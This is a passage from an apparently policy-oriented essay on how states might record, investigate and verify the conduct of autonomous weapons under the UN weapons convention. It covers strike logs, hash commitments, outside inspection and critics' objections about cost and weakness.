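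A cheap memory card can easily hold the pictures in the log. A greyscale picture of 200 by 200 pixels takes up 40 kilobytes, so one picture a second for forty minutes comes to 96 megabytes. But the card is destroyed when the munition explodes, so the weapon would have to transmit the essential part of the log before it strikes. Over a weak link that carries 10 kilobits a second, one uncompressed picture takes 32 seconds to send, and jamming may block transmission altogether. Designers could compress the pictures, send only the part around the target, or fit a recorder that survives the impact, like those on airliners.

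Another advantage in aviation is that the accident investigator does not work for the airline. Under international rules, the investigator's purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, so crews and manufacturers are more willing to cooperate. Armies usually investigate their own strikes. The December draft would have required "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations, which an army could satisfy by using its own investigators. Records are more useful when someone outside the unit can compel their release, and in most countries that would require a separate law.

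### Could other states check?

A state that accepted these rules would want to know whether its rivals were following them. The convention has traditionally involved little checking. Its mine protocol, for example, includes reliability figures but provides no inspectors to measure them. Software is harder to inspect than mines, because an army could show visitors an approved network and later load a different one without changing how the weapon looks.

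States are also unwilling to disclose much about their weapons. On the day the GGE adopted its report, Türkiye said that nothing in it should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology, according to the United Nations transcript. The December draft encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews. The United Kingdom's delegate considered this the most valuable part of the paragraph because it could build confidence in how carefully other states review their weapons. States would still not learn from the exchange whether a particular weapon had passed its review.

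Hashes, which are short digital codes computed from files, could let armies show that records are unaltered without revealing secrets in advance. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep detailed records of engagements and lodge only a hash of each record with an international body. If a dispute arose, the army could hand over the record, and the body could confirm that nobody had altered it since. States could do the same with an approved network. A matching hash would not prove that a record was true, however. Unless inspectors could also examine weapons in the field, an army could invent a record before lodging its hash, or lodge the hash of a network it never installed.

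Outsiders can check some of the navigate function's assurances without any cooperation. When a drone strays into a neighbouring country and crashes, investigators can measure how far it went. They may not know which boundary its user had set, but if the country is not at war, the drone had clearly left any lawful area. A false engagement inside the battle area is much harder to interpret. Outsiders who find a destroyed lorry cannot tell from the crater whether a network misclassified it, a person ordered the strike, or the lorry was carrying ammunition.

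### Too weak or too costly

Critics who want a ban regard the GGE's text as far too weak. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the final report does not fully reflect the progress states made, although it considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots objected after the Review Conference that the new mandate would delay a ban on weapons that target people. Assurances about error rates cannot answer an objection to machines killing people at all, because that objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake.

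In practice, a certificate might encourage armies to use the weapon outside the conditions it was certified for. A commander who has heard that the munition "passed at 0.1 per cent" may forget that it passed in daylight over farmland. This happens with other certified products, and is a reason to print those conditions next to the number or to design the weapon so that it cannot start outside them.

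Others object that the rules would hold back armies that obey them. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that his government saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could do much to reduce harm under IHL. If the weapons do reduce harm, rules that delay them could lead to more civilian deaths. But an army can know that a weapon reduces harm only if it has measured how often the weapon strikes the wrong object, and that measurement accounts for most of the cost of these assurances. Freezing the weights, keeping logs and fitting a boundary monitor cost little by comparison.

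The cost of these assurances could also vary with the danger. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea needs fewer conditions in its operating envelope than a munition that searches farmland for vehicles. The American directive already exempts some defensive systems from senior review. Small states would still struggle to pay for thousands of realistic trials. They could share test ranges and images, or buy weapons that come with test evidence, although the exporter may have tested them in a very different landscape.

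Liivoja's abstract lists another difficulty, the military value of being unpredictable to the enemy. A weapon can be predictable to its user but not to its target, since only the user needs to know the boundary, the threshold and the envelope. This secrecy becomes a problem when a state has to prove its compliance to others. If it publishes the envelope, its enemies learn which weather, camouflage or smoke will stop the weapon, but if it doesn't, other states have to trust that an envelope exists.
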